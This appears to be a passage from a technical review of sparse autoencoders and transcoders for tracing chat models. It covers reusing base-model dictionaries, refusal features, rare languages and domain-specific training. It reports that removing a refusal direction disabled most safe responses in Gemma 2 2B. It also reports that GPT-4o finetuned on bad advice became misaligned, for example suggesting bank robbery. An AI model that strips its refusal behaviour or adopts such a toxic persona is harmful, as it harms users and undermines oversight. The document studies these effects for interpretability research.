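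where $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features active on the two activations. The explained ratio (ER) is below 1 if the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It was between 0.3 and 0.7. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so this means that roughly 18 to 67 of them were the same in both models.

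These results show that a base SAE can activate different features to express much of what finetuning changed. They are weaker evidence that finetuning adds nothing new. An explained ratio of 0.5 means that the SAE's error is half as large as the entire change between the two models, so the SAE could still be missing many chat concepts. The low overlap also comes partly from selecting tokens whose activations differ a lot.

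Their case study is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active each is on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then combined the decoder vectors of the top $k$ features, with non-negative weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. With 64 features, the cosine similarity was 0.51 for features chosen using the chat model's activations and 0.34 for those chosen using the base model's. Only five features were in both sets.

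The features chosen in the chat model had strong causal effects. When Galichin and colleagues removed their combined direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true refusal direction. Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time. The direction built from features chosen in the base model was much less effective. Removing it lowered the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused refusals on under 5% of harmless prompts.

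A base SAE therefore contains features that control refusal, and most of them are not the ones that respond to harmful instructions in the base model. But with a cosine similarity of 0.51, the 64 features leave out about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length. The method probably understates how well the SAE can represent refusal, because it excludes features for harmless requests, which would need negative weights. The case study also has no SAE trained on chat text for comparison, so it can't show whether a better dictionary would capture refusal with far fewer features.

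The chat model received the instruction in its chat template, while the base model received the bare instruction followed by a line break. Some of the difference between the two sets of features may therefore come from the template rather than from finetuning.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used the same approach on a much larger model, GPT-4o. When they finetuned it on incorrect advice in one narrow area, it often gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They chose this text because they expected the representations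 that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining.

They applied the SAE to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after finetuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's decoder vector to the activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these represents a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned versions.

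This is good evidence that an SAE trained on ordinary text can find features that matter for safety in a chat model, even after the model is finetuned further and the SAE is not retrained. It also fits the frequency argument, because malicious characters are common in ordinary writing, unlike assistant refusals. But Wang and colleagues were searching for features that control a behaviour, and such a search can succeed even if the dictionary misses a great deal. Finding ten useful features out of 2.1 million does not measure how much of the computation behind a particular answer the SAE would explain.

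### What successful transfer can hide

Average reconstruction can look good even if the dictionary misses a rare concept. Suppose that finetuning introduces a concept that matters on one token in 1,000, and that the base SAE's unexplained variance on those tokens rises from 20% to 100%. If all tokens contribute equally to the variance, the average rises by only 0.08 percentage points, far less than the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues measured for switching models.

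If the drift hypothesis is right, using a base model's dictionary on the chat model should cause more trouble for labels than for error nodes. A feature whose activity has drifted still has the same decoder vector, so it can still help reconstruct the chat model's activations. But a label based on text run through the base model may not describe what activates the feature in the chat model, so the examples used for labelling should come from the chat model.

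Steering experiments do not settle this question because they only use a feature's decoder vector. To appear correctly in a trace, the feature also has to activate on the right inputs, which depends on its encoder. For example, adding an SAE feature's decoder vector to the model's activations could cause refusals even if the feature is inactive on a request that the model refuses.

### Finetuning changes what a transcoder has to copy

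Transcoders face another problem. An SAE can work well on a chat model if the activations resemble the base model's, but a transcoder also has to match the chat model's MLPs, which finetuning can change. Let $x$ be the input to an MLP in the chat model and $T$ a transcoder trained on the base model. The error is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - T(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)}_{\text{change in the MLP}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - T(x)}_{\text{error in copying the base MLP}}.$$

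Better training on the base model can shrink the last term, but the change in the MLP would remain in the error node even if the transcoder copied the base MLP perfectly on every input. Friedman and Song's edited facts show how damaging this can be even when only a few MLPs change.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* includes an experiment that measures how much the change in the MLPs matters. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version finetuned to write long chains of reasoning. The experiment replaces the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's and leaves everything else unchanged. Inserting perfect base-model transcoders into the reasoning model would produce exactly the same hybrid.

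The hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the base model. It also showed little sign of reasoning on benchmarks. Retraining only the hybrid's MLPs to match the reasoning model reduced the disagreement to 8.5%, so the MLPs account for most of it.

Ordinary chat finetuning may change MLPs less than this. *Transcoder Adapters* cites earlier work finding that safety finetuning changes MLP weights only minimally, but in a way that separates the activations of safe and unsafe requests. If that holds generally, the error from reusing a base transcoder could be small on average but large on refusals. The 28.5% also isn't the share of a graph that would run through error nodes, because differences in the hybrid build up over layers, whereas a local replacement model corrects the error at each layer.

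### Which model were the Gemma Scope transcoders trained on?

Researchers already trace chat models with base-model transcoders, and the mismatch is sometimes easy to miss. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether a line of generated code is correct from its attribution graph. They trace the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with what they call the corresponding Gemma Scope transcoders. But Lieberum and colleagues released only one suite of transcoders, for the base version, as the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* confirms. Zhao and colleagues, whose method *CodeCircuit* extends, had trained transcoders on the chat model they were tracing.

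*CodeCircuit* computes statistics for each graph, such as the number of active features, the total influence of error nodes and how densely the nodes are connected. A classifier then uses these statistics to predict errors in Python, Java and C++ code, with GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scores 80 for Python, 68 for Java and 72 for C++. Methods based on the model's output probabilities score between 43 and 58.

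Mismatch doesn't necessarily undermine these predictions, because a classifier can use any statistic that differs between correct and incorrect code, whether or not the graph is a complete explanation. The interpretation of the statistics is more doubtful. He, Zhao and colleagues treat a high share of influence from error nodes as a sign of uncertainty in the model's reasoning, or of "opaque heuristics". With these transcoders, the high share could equally come from the change in the MLPs or from code that was rare in the training text. Repeating the analysis with transcoders trained on the chat model would help separate these explanations.

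They also report a causal test in which the model wrote a binary search with a bug that can cause an infinite loop. The bug disappeared when they suppressed one feature, which they labeled a "greedy matching" heuristic. This shows that a base-model transcoder can contain a feature that affects the chat model's code. But this is only one example, and fixing the bug does not confirm that the feature represents greedy matching.

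### A causal check on base-model SAEs

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) were more explicit about the mismatch. Their paper, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how chat models represent negation when translating between languages. For Gemma 3 4B they had SAEs trained on the chat model, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B they had to use SAEs trained on the base models. They cited reports that these SAEs reconstruct chat activations well, and also tested the features causally.

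For each model, they chose one feature that was more active on negated English sentences than on otherwise identical positive ones. They then added or subtracted its decoder vector while the model translated. A trial succeeded only if the translation's polarity flipped while the rest of the meaning and the target language stayed the same.

| Model | SAE trained on | Success rates across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese |
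|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Chat model | 91% to 97% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Base model | 93% to 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 57% to 92% |

The Qwen SAE worked as well as the matched Gemma SAE. Llama's lowest results were for Vietnamese, where adding negation worked 72% of the time and removing it 57%. But removing Vietnamese negation in Llama was also comparatively hard with a direction computed from the activations instead of an SAE, which worked 75% of the time, so the base-model SAE is probably not the only reason for the low results.

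Nguyen and colleagues also checked which words activate the features in the chat models. All three features largely distinguish negated sentences from positive ones, though the Llama feature is active less often in Vietnamese. Together with the steering results, this tests both the encoder and the decoder, so it is better evidence than steering alone. However, negation is very common in web text, so a base-model SAE should have little trouble learning it. Success with negation is much weaker evidence that a base-model SAE would work for refusals. These are also SAEs, so the result doesn't show that a transcoder would reproduce what the chat model's MLPs do with negation.

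### When reuse is reasonable

Using a base model's dictionary on the chat version is safest when the concept being studied is common in the dictionary's training text and the chat model differs little from the base model. Showing that a single feature affects behaviour also requires much less of the dictionary than showing that a graph contains the main causes of an output. If the dictionary lacks a feature for one of those causes, the claim about the graph can be wrong even when the claim about the single feature is right.

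A reasonable minimum for an SAE is to repeat the earlier checks of error, labels and causal effects on the chat model, using prompts like those of interest. Loss should not be the only measure, because it diverged widely from explained variance in Qwen.

Transcoders need an additional check, which is fairly cheap because it doesn't involve training anything. A researcher can record the inputs to the chat model's MLPs on a prompt, run the base model's MLPs on the same inputs, and compare the outputs:

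$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the chat MLP's average output. This is the relative error that a perfect copy of the base MLP would have at that token and layer. If it is already large on the tokens that matter, a base-model transcoder is unsuitable, and further training on base-model activations would not fix it. If it is small, the change in the MLP is not the main problem, but the transcoder may still copy the base MLP poorly on chat text.

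A transcoder can reconstruct MLP outputs well and still change the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as some methods based on the model's own neurons, but changed the model's predictions substantially more. This may be partly because the neuron methods were also trained to match the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found that, even on the base model used for training, their transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs with the same number of active features. Success with an SAE is therefore a poor guide to how well a transcoder for the same model will do.

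If a dictionary trained on the chat model exists, such as the CLTs in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the main reason to use a base-model dictionary is to compare the two models with the same set of features.

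## Do rare languages and specialised subjects lose features too?

If a dictionary misses refusals because web pages rarely contain them, it should also miss concepts from any language or subject that its training text barely covers. Fairly direct evidence from SAEs supports this for specialised subjects, but the published experiments on languages only come close to testing it.

### Which features a rare language would lose

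Suppose that one token in 1,000 of a dictionary's training text is Thai. A feature for Thai in general, active on a fifth of Thai tokens, would be active on 1 in 5,000 tokens overall, more often than the cooking recipes in the earlier example. A concept that appears only in Thai text, on 1 in 10,000 Thai tokens, would appear once in 10 million tokens overall, and many dictionaries would have no feature for it. The dictionary could then have good features for recognising Thai but few for what a Thai sentence is about. Concepts that the model represents the same way in every language are an exception, because the dictionary can learn features for them from English text.

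In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for features specific to one of 15 languages. They used SAEs that reconstruct MLP outputs, the same vectors that a transcoder has to produce. A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, while no other language reached half the same rate.

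Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, with SAEs trained on a multilingual collection of web text. Of the SAEs' two million features, 540 passed the test, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on the others. For Gemma 2 they used Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained mainly on English text. These also had language-specific features, distributed similarly across layers.

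So an SAE trained mainly on English can still learn features for other languages. We can't tell from this comparison how many it loses, because the two sets of SAEs also differ in the model, the type of SAE and, for the smaller Gemma model, the number of features. The search also covers only features active on at least a tenth of a language's tokens, which, by the arithmetic above, are the ones a dictionary would lose last.

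One test by Andrylie and colleagues could in principle distinguish the SAE's failures from the model's. They identified the language of a text by counting which language's features were active, and compared this with counting language-specific neurons, which doesn't require an SAE. With Llama, the SAE features did almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool, and the neurons did poorly. With Gemma, both methods roughly matched fastText overall but did worse on certain languages. If a language is hard for the neurons too, missing SAE features can't be the whole explanation. But the method favours languages with more features, as Andrylie and colleagues point out, so low accuracy isn't a reliable measure of either missing SAE features or the model's own weakness in a language.

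Labels are also less reliable across languages. One feature that passed the test for Japanese activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish one also activates on verb endings in Romance languages. Someone who named the Japanese feature from Japanese examples would misread a Bulgarian trace, even if the error nodes were small.

### Removing the translation features

In a small experiment with transcoders, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*) prompted Gemma 2 2B in English to translate common words such as "love" and "dog" into French, German and Spanish. The model got all the translations right, so weakness in these languages is not an issue here.

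To find the features responsible, they took the five most active features on each token at each layer, then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across the prompt. Some of the resulting groups represent the target language. To test one of these groups, they set its features to zero and activated the group for a different language. The test succeeds if, for example, a request for the French word now produces the Spanish one.

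This worked 98% of the time with Gemma Scope SAEs, but only about 27% of the time with Gemma Scope transcoders. With the transcoders, they could find groups with a causal effect for only seven of the 11 words. On some prompts, they could remove essentially all the top features without changing the output. They attribute this "at least in part" to information in the error term.

That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a graph of such a prompt could show a clear set of French features that the output hardly depends on. But the experiment doesn't isolate the error term. The SAEs read the residual stream, which contains everything the model has computed so far, so deleting a language feature there removes the information no matter which component wrote it, whereas deleting a transcoder feature removes only one MLP's contribution. Attention can still carry the word "French" from the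 prompt to the final position without passing through any MLP, and features outside the top five also remain active.

The two tests also treated error differently. In the SAE runs, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output, which discards the SAE's error. The transcoder runs kept the error term, which can preserve the original answer. For the transcoders, they also used a looser threshold for linking features and did not filter out features that are active on a lot of text.

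It is even less clear that training-data mismatch caused the low success rate. The SAEs and transcoders come from the same release, and the SAEs did well on the same three languages. The transcoders also contained the language features that Hanna and colleagues had identified by hand in a circuit-tracer demonstration. French, German and Spanish are common languages, and apart from the translated words the prompts were in English. A more informative experiment would use a language that is scarce in the training text, and would remove the error terms and the features separately to see which the answer depends on.

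### A weak model or a weak dictionary?

A language that is rare in a dictionary's training text is usually rare in the model's too, so either shortage could explain a poor graph. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, come closest to separating the two causes, because they varied the languages in the model's training text while keeping the dictionary's constant.

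They trained four small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so Arabic was only 2.5% of the text for the most English-heavy model. They then trained a CLT for each model on activations sampled evenly from all five languages, because they expected an uneven sample to bias the features towards the dominant language. The frequency argument predicts the same bias, but they did not train a CLT on an uneven sample to check.

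One of Harrasse and colleagues' prompts asks for the opposite of "men". In most languages, the graphs contain a group of features for men and women that leads to the right answer. In Arabic, this group was missing from the graph for the 90% English model, and that model got the answer wrong. The group was present when the English share was down to 50%. The CLTs all had the same balance of languages, so the model is a more likely cause of the gap than the CLT. Adding the missing group's decoder vectors to the residual stream produced the correct Arabic answer, so the later layers could use the concept when it was present. However, Harrasse and colleagues tried a range of strengths to find one that worked, which made success more likely.

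Checking the model's answer is useful well beyond this example. If the model gets the answer right, it must have done the necessary computation somewhere, so a graph without it is missing something. The combinations suggest different causes:

| Model's answer | Expected features | Error nodes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Missing | Large | The dictionary misses part of the computation |
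| Right | Missing | Small | The model used another route, or the features have misleading labels |
| Wrong | Missing | Small | The model did not do the computation |
| Wrong | Missing | Large | Unclear, since both may be weak |

The last row is probably common for rare languages.

Tokenisation is a further complication because Arabic words took 1.97 tokens on average in these models, compared with 1.53 for English, even though the tokeniser's training data contained the same amount of text in each language. Harrasse and colleagues classed 89% of the Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of the English ones. The first few layers have to join these fragments into words before the model can use the words' meaning.

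Splitting words into more tokens could by itself lower an Arabic prompt's replacement score. In the earlier chain example, five steps that are each 90% explained give a score of 0.59. Two extra steps to assemble a word would lower it to $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, even though each step is still 90% explained. A sample with equal numbers of Arabic and English tokens would also contain about 22% fewer Arabic words than English words.

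Harrasse and colleagues report high replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8 for their CLTs but don't break them down by language, so good scores in English and French could hide a poor one in Arabic. Even a breakdown would need careful interpretation because of tokenisation. A more informative test would compare two CLTs on the same Arabic prompts, with the language model unchanged. One CLT would be trained on a balanced sample and the other mostly on English. Harrasse and colleagues have released their models and code, so other researchers should be able to run this experiment.

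Harrasse and colleagues' results also suggest where to look for missing features. In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers tend to be active in several languages, while features in the early and late layers are more often specific to one. A CLT trained mostly on English should therefore miss the fewest features for other languages in the middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues agree about the late layers but found that the features shared by the most languages are in the early and middle layers. The results may differ because Andrylie and colleagues studied only very frequent features, which would exclude most of the single-token features that make up most of Harrasse and colleagues' earliest layers.

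If the damage is in fact greatest in the late layers, it would be close to the output, where an error directly affects the answer. The graph might show the concept but not how the model chose the word for it in the right language. Gaps in the early layers would instead disconnect the concept from the words of the prompt.

### An SAE trained only on medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) compared SAEs trained only on medical text with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. In line with the frequency argument, they expected the narrower training text to leave more features for finer distinctions within medicine.

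The SAEs were trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and had from about 16,000 to one million features. The training text was about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, a sixth of what Draye and colleagues used for their Llama CLT.

At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs. Inserting the medical SAEs' reconstructions into the model also damaged its predictions less. The gain in explained variance is probably larger than the 5.8 percentage points that Kissane and colleagues found when they matched the training text to chat. That would make sense, since chat conversations, unlike medical questions, cover almost every subject.

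The medical SAEs had features for concepts such as taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, whereas many Gemma Scope features represented frequent but uninformative tokens. In both automated and human evaluations, the medical features matched clinically meaningful concepts.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what remained in the error. They fitted a linear map $B$ to predict the SAE's error from the original activation,

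$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \approx B\,x + b,$$

and measured how much of the error it accounts for. If a simple linear map can predict the error, the SAE has probably missed directions that the model uses and that a better dictionary could learn. The predictable part was smaller for the medical SAEs. This supports the idea that some of Gemma Scope's error on medicine consists of learnable features rather than an unavoidable cost of sparsity. The measure isn't perfect, though. An SAE that always returned 90% of the correct activation would have a completely predictable error without missing a single feature.

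It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from medicine. About 94% of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform layout. An SAE can reduce its error a lot by fitting exam phrasing and lists of options, and that reduction wouldn't carry over to a doctor's notes or a patient's question. Google also trained the Gemma Scope SAEs by its own procedure, so the SAEs being compared differ in more than their training text. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement is specific to the subject by training an SAE of the same design on exam questions in law or history.

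O'Neill and colleagues go further and suggest that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain needs. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because their SAEs still leave some error, part of which has no linear explanation.

It is also uncertain whether this result applies to transcoders. The gain from training on medical text could be large at layers where the MLP retrieves facts about diseases and negligible elsewhere.

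### Transcoders for images

Images differ from web text about as much as any prompt can. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for every layer of the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text. A separate network converts each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes as if they were tokens.

They chose the training data to cover both kinds of input:

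| Data | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 144,000 | 2,048 tokens each |
| ImageNet | 144,000 | One image with a caption |
| Cauldron | 72,000 | One image with questions and answers |

Images appear in 60% of the examples but make up at most about 16% of the tokens, because text examples are much longer. The frequency argument depends on tokens, so this mix favours text much more than the number of examples suggests. When a specialised source is added to a transcoder's training data, its share is also better measured in tokens.

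Yang and colleagues used these transcoders to build attribution graphs, including error nodes, for cases such as arithmetic shown in a picture and a hand with six fingers. They found that visually similar features tend to be active together. Features that combine a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. If the lower layers process images largely separately from text, a transcoder trained only on text would probably lack features for much of that processing.

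This fits with the earlier finding that SAEs trained only on text from Claude 3 Sonnet had features that respond to images. Those SAEs were at the middle of the model, where a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name may already activate the same concept. A dictionary can have a feature for the bridge but lack features for the edges and shapes that lead to it. A trace would then begin with the recognised object, and the steps that recognised it would be in error nodes.

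Yang and colleagues did not set out to compare their transcoders with text-only ones, so it is still unclear how much the image data helps. Gemma Scope 2 also has transcoders for this model, and running both sets on the same images would be an easy first test, although their designs differ. Yang and colleagues checked their circuits by changing features in a version of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. A successful check confirms that a circuit works in that version, but it is weaker evidence about the original model, especially for images where the transcoders approximate the MLPs poorly.

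### Could mismatch explain error patterns in arithmetic and logic?

Mismatch could also affect studies that compare graphs across subjects. Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, uses attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's step-by-step answers. The tasks were Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with nested brackets and school-level word problems. A classifier uses statistics of each step's graph, including the influence of error nodes, to predict whether the step is correct. *CodeCircuit* extends this method, including the classifier, to code.

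The table shows how well classifiers trained on one kind of problem work on the others, with 50 again meaning chance.

| Classifier trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes in different tasks leave different patterns in the computation. They may well be right, since evaluating "not (True or False)" and working out the price of 12 apples presumably involve different features, and there is no obvious reason for them to fail in the same way.

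But their transcoders learned from web text, which probably contains many more sentences like those in word problems than nested Boolean expressions. The error nodes could therefore differ in size between tasks for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that error nodes supply 30% of the influence in correct steps of word problems and 40% in incorrect ones, compared with 50% and 60% for Boolean expressions. A classifier trained on word problems might learn to flag any step above 35%. It would then flag every Boolean step and score no better than chance, even though mistakes raise the error nodes' share by 10 percentage points in both tasks.

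The results fit this explanation loosely. Transfer is best between Boolean expressions and arithmetic, which look alike and may be about equally unfamiliar to the transcoders. But they also have similar structure, so similar reasoning mistakes would explain the transfer equally well. A shift in the level of error also can't easily explain a score clearly below 50, which would require the relationship to reverse. The two scores below 50 may partly be noise, because only about 0.2% of Boolean steps were wrong and the Boolean test set, a fifth of the data, contains around 50 mistakes.

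To test different training text, Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders further on LMSYS-Chat-1M and repeated the evaluation within each task. The score rose slightly for Boolean expressions (to 76.0) and word problems (to 72.0) and fell slightly for arithmetic (to 91.4). They conclude that chat data makes no consistent difference, which is fair for their purpose. The result provides little evidence about mismatch in these tasks, because ordinary chats probably contain few nested expressions, and they did not repeat the tests across tasks.

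A classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a transcoder fits. If the model tends to make mistakes on unusual expressions and the transcoders also have larger errors on them, the error nodes help the classifier predict the model's mistakes. Better-matched transcoders might then make the graphs more complete but the classifier less accurate.

Their interventions show that the transcoders contain at least some of the relevant features. In one example, the model multiplied too early when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Setting a single multiplication feature in the last layer to zero made it do the addition first and reach the correct answer, 147. Multiplication is common on the web, so the frequency argument would predict that the transcoders have a feature for it. The example doesn't show that they cover Boolean logic equally well.

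The statistics already include the influence of error nodes, so researchers could easily compare its average on correct steps across tasks. They could then subtract each task's average from every statistic and retrain the classifiers. If transfer improved a lot, differences in overall level would explain much of the apparent specificity. Those differences could still come from the tasks themselves, so the decisive test would use transcoders trained on text that included many Boolean and arithmetic expressions.

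### Can the training text be too narrow?

A dictionary trained on medical exams gets no training signal to learn features for anything that the exams don't contain. If it has more features than there are concepts in the exams, it may also divide a single concept into many narrow variants, which is known as feature splitting.

O'Neill and colleagues see splitting mainly as a problem with broad training text. They also mention absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where a reader would expect the general one. They think training on a narrow subject lets the SAE learn mainly the relevant features.

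This is convincing for a small dictionary, which has room for only the most valuable features, but less so for their largest SAE, which has a million features for one kind of text. Once the common medical concepts all have features, the next most valuable feature may be one that divides a concept more finely. In Michaud and colleagues' simulations, SAEs kept lowering the loss by making such divisions when a concept was continuous. Exam questions also repeat stock phrases, and Olah's toy example suggests that a transcoder might learn such phrases whole. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English may similarly have more fine-grained features than other languages because it dominates the training text.

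High interpretability scores are inconclusive here because a very narrow feature can be easy to describe. Andrylie and colleagues found that features specific to fewer languages generally had better explanations. A medical SAE could therefore score well partly because it had split its concepts into narrow, simple features.

Splitting is a milder problem for a trace than losing features. As with the refusal feature in the earlier small graph, ten features for different kinds of chest pain can replace one general feature without adding error, and a reader can manually group the ones that remain after pruning.

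Losing general features is worse, because it creates new errors. Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE, for example, did clearly worse on the Pile than the SAE trained on it. A dictionary trained on medical text probably keeps features for ordinary grammar and numbers, since that text is full of them. The danger is in prompts that combine medicine with something else. If a chatbot refuses to give a user the lethal dose of a painkiller, a dictionary trained on medical exam questions may have an excellent feature for the drug but none for the refusal.

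The training text therefore needs to match the whole prompt, including its format and the behaviour under study, not just its subject. One way to do this is to mix specialised and general text, as Yang and colleagues did with images. Another is to keep a general dictionary and add features to it.

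## How can a transcoder be fitted to the prompts one wants to trace?

A researcher who finds large errors on one kind of prompt can train a new dictionary on a different mix of text, finetune an existing one, train a second dictionary on the first one's errors, or model only what finetuning changed in the language model. Most published tests of these methods use SAEs. The main exceptions are Google DeepMind's chat transcoders for Gemma 3 and a method called transcoder adapters.

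### Adding more of the relevant text

The simplest change is to add more text about the rare subject to the training data. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes trying this with Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers wanted features specific to biological weapons, but even their SAE with 34 million features had few. The closest ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general. After the researchers added machine-written text about biological weapons to the training mix, the features that best predicted harmful prompts on the subject represented particular aspects of it.

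The frequency argument predicts this. If a share $m$ of the training tokens comes from the special text, a concept's frequency becomes

$$p' = (1-m)\,p_{\text{general}} + m\,p_{\text{special}}.$$

Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text and once in 10,000 tokens of the special text. If $m$ is 1%, it occurs about once in a million tokens of the mix, or 1,000 times more often than in general text. Going by Templeton and colleagues' results, the concept would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features on general text but only about a million on the mix. Other concepts become at most 1% rarer, so they are affected little.

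Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and gives no figures. It is also unclear how well features learned from machine-written text work on human-written text, because some may respond to the generator's style. One easy check would be to look for the new features on human-written text about the same subject. With a transcoder, repeated phrases could also produce the kind of memorised features that Olah found in the toy layer.

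The method requires a full training run, and the researcher has to know in advance which subject will matter.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

Finetuning an existing transcoder avoids most of the compute needed to train a new one. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat-model dictionary from the weights of the matching base-model dictionary, then trained it on the chat model's own replies to users' messages, including messages from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They did this for SAEs and transcoders at all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and for CLTs at the two smallest sizes.

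According to McDougall and colleagues, starting from the base dictionary speeds up training and helps keep the number of active features stable. It also makes the two dictionaries directly comparable, because each feature in the chat dictionary began as a particular feature in the base one. A researcher could trace the same prompt in both models and see which features changed. But the loss doesn't require a feature to keep its meaning, so the researcher would need to check any labels carried over from the base dictionary.

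The paper doesn't report before-and-after scores, a token count, or computing time for this step. The best indications of its value still come from SAEs, such as the improvement in the refusal direction that Yeo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B.

Some of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also have a linear shortcut from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

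The shortcut lowers the error for a given number of active features. It could also help with finetuning, since $W_{\text{skip}}$ can absorb any roughly linear part of the change in an MLP. The error node would then shrink without any new feature appearing. The graph would connect later nodes to earlier ones through the shortcut but would not describe what the layer did.

Reconstruction error may be the wrong thing to minimise when a few tokens decide the outcome. For a small number of dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues used a short finetuning phase with the loss

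$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the dictionary's output replaces the real activations. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the second term to the size of the first, so $\beta$ sets their relative weight. This favours features that affect predictions over features that merely account for a lot of variance.

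### Finding enough text to finetune on

Finetuning takes millions of tokens, but a researcher may have only a handful of examples. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) make up the shortfall by searching a large corpus for text that resembles the examples. They call an SAE finetuned on this text a specialised SAE.

In their main test, they started with a 16,384-feature SAE for Google's original Gemma 2B. The SAE had already been trained on the web collection OpenWebText. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a search query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, then finetuned the SAE on the retrieved text. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four A6000 graphics cards.

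They then inserted the SAE's reconstructions into the model and measured how well the model predicted physics text. With the same number of active features, the specialised SAE did better than one finetuned on all of OpenWebText. Both SAEs had extra training on text from the same corpus, so the improvement came from changing how often physics appeared, which makes this a fairly clean test of the frequency argument.

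The search method mattered a lot. Text found by matching keywords helped on physics papers, but much less on physics questions in an instruction format. Text found by using a neural network to compare the meanings of passages helped on both. Training repeatedly on the seed examples improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, probably because the SAE was fitting the layout of the seed text. Finetuning on a few dozen refusals with similar wording could easily cause the same problem. Test prompts should therefore differ in format from the training examples, and the prompts to be traced should stay out of training.

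For chat prompts, the corpus to search would have to be conversation logs rather than web pages.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialised SAEs in a circuit, which is closer to tracing. They trained a classifier on the small model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then built a graph of the SAE features behind its decisions, removed those responsible for the gender effect, and tested the classifier on a balanced set.

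| SAEs used to find the features | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% |
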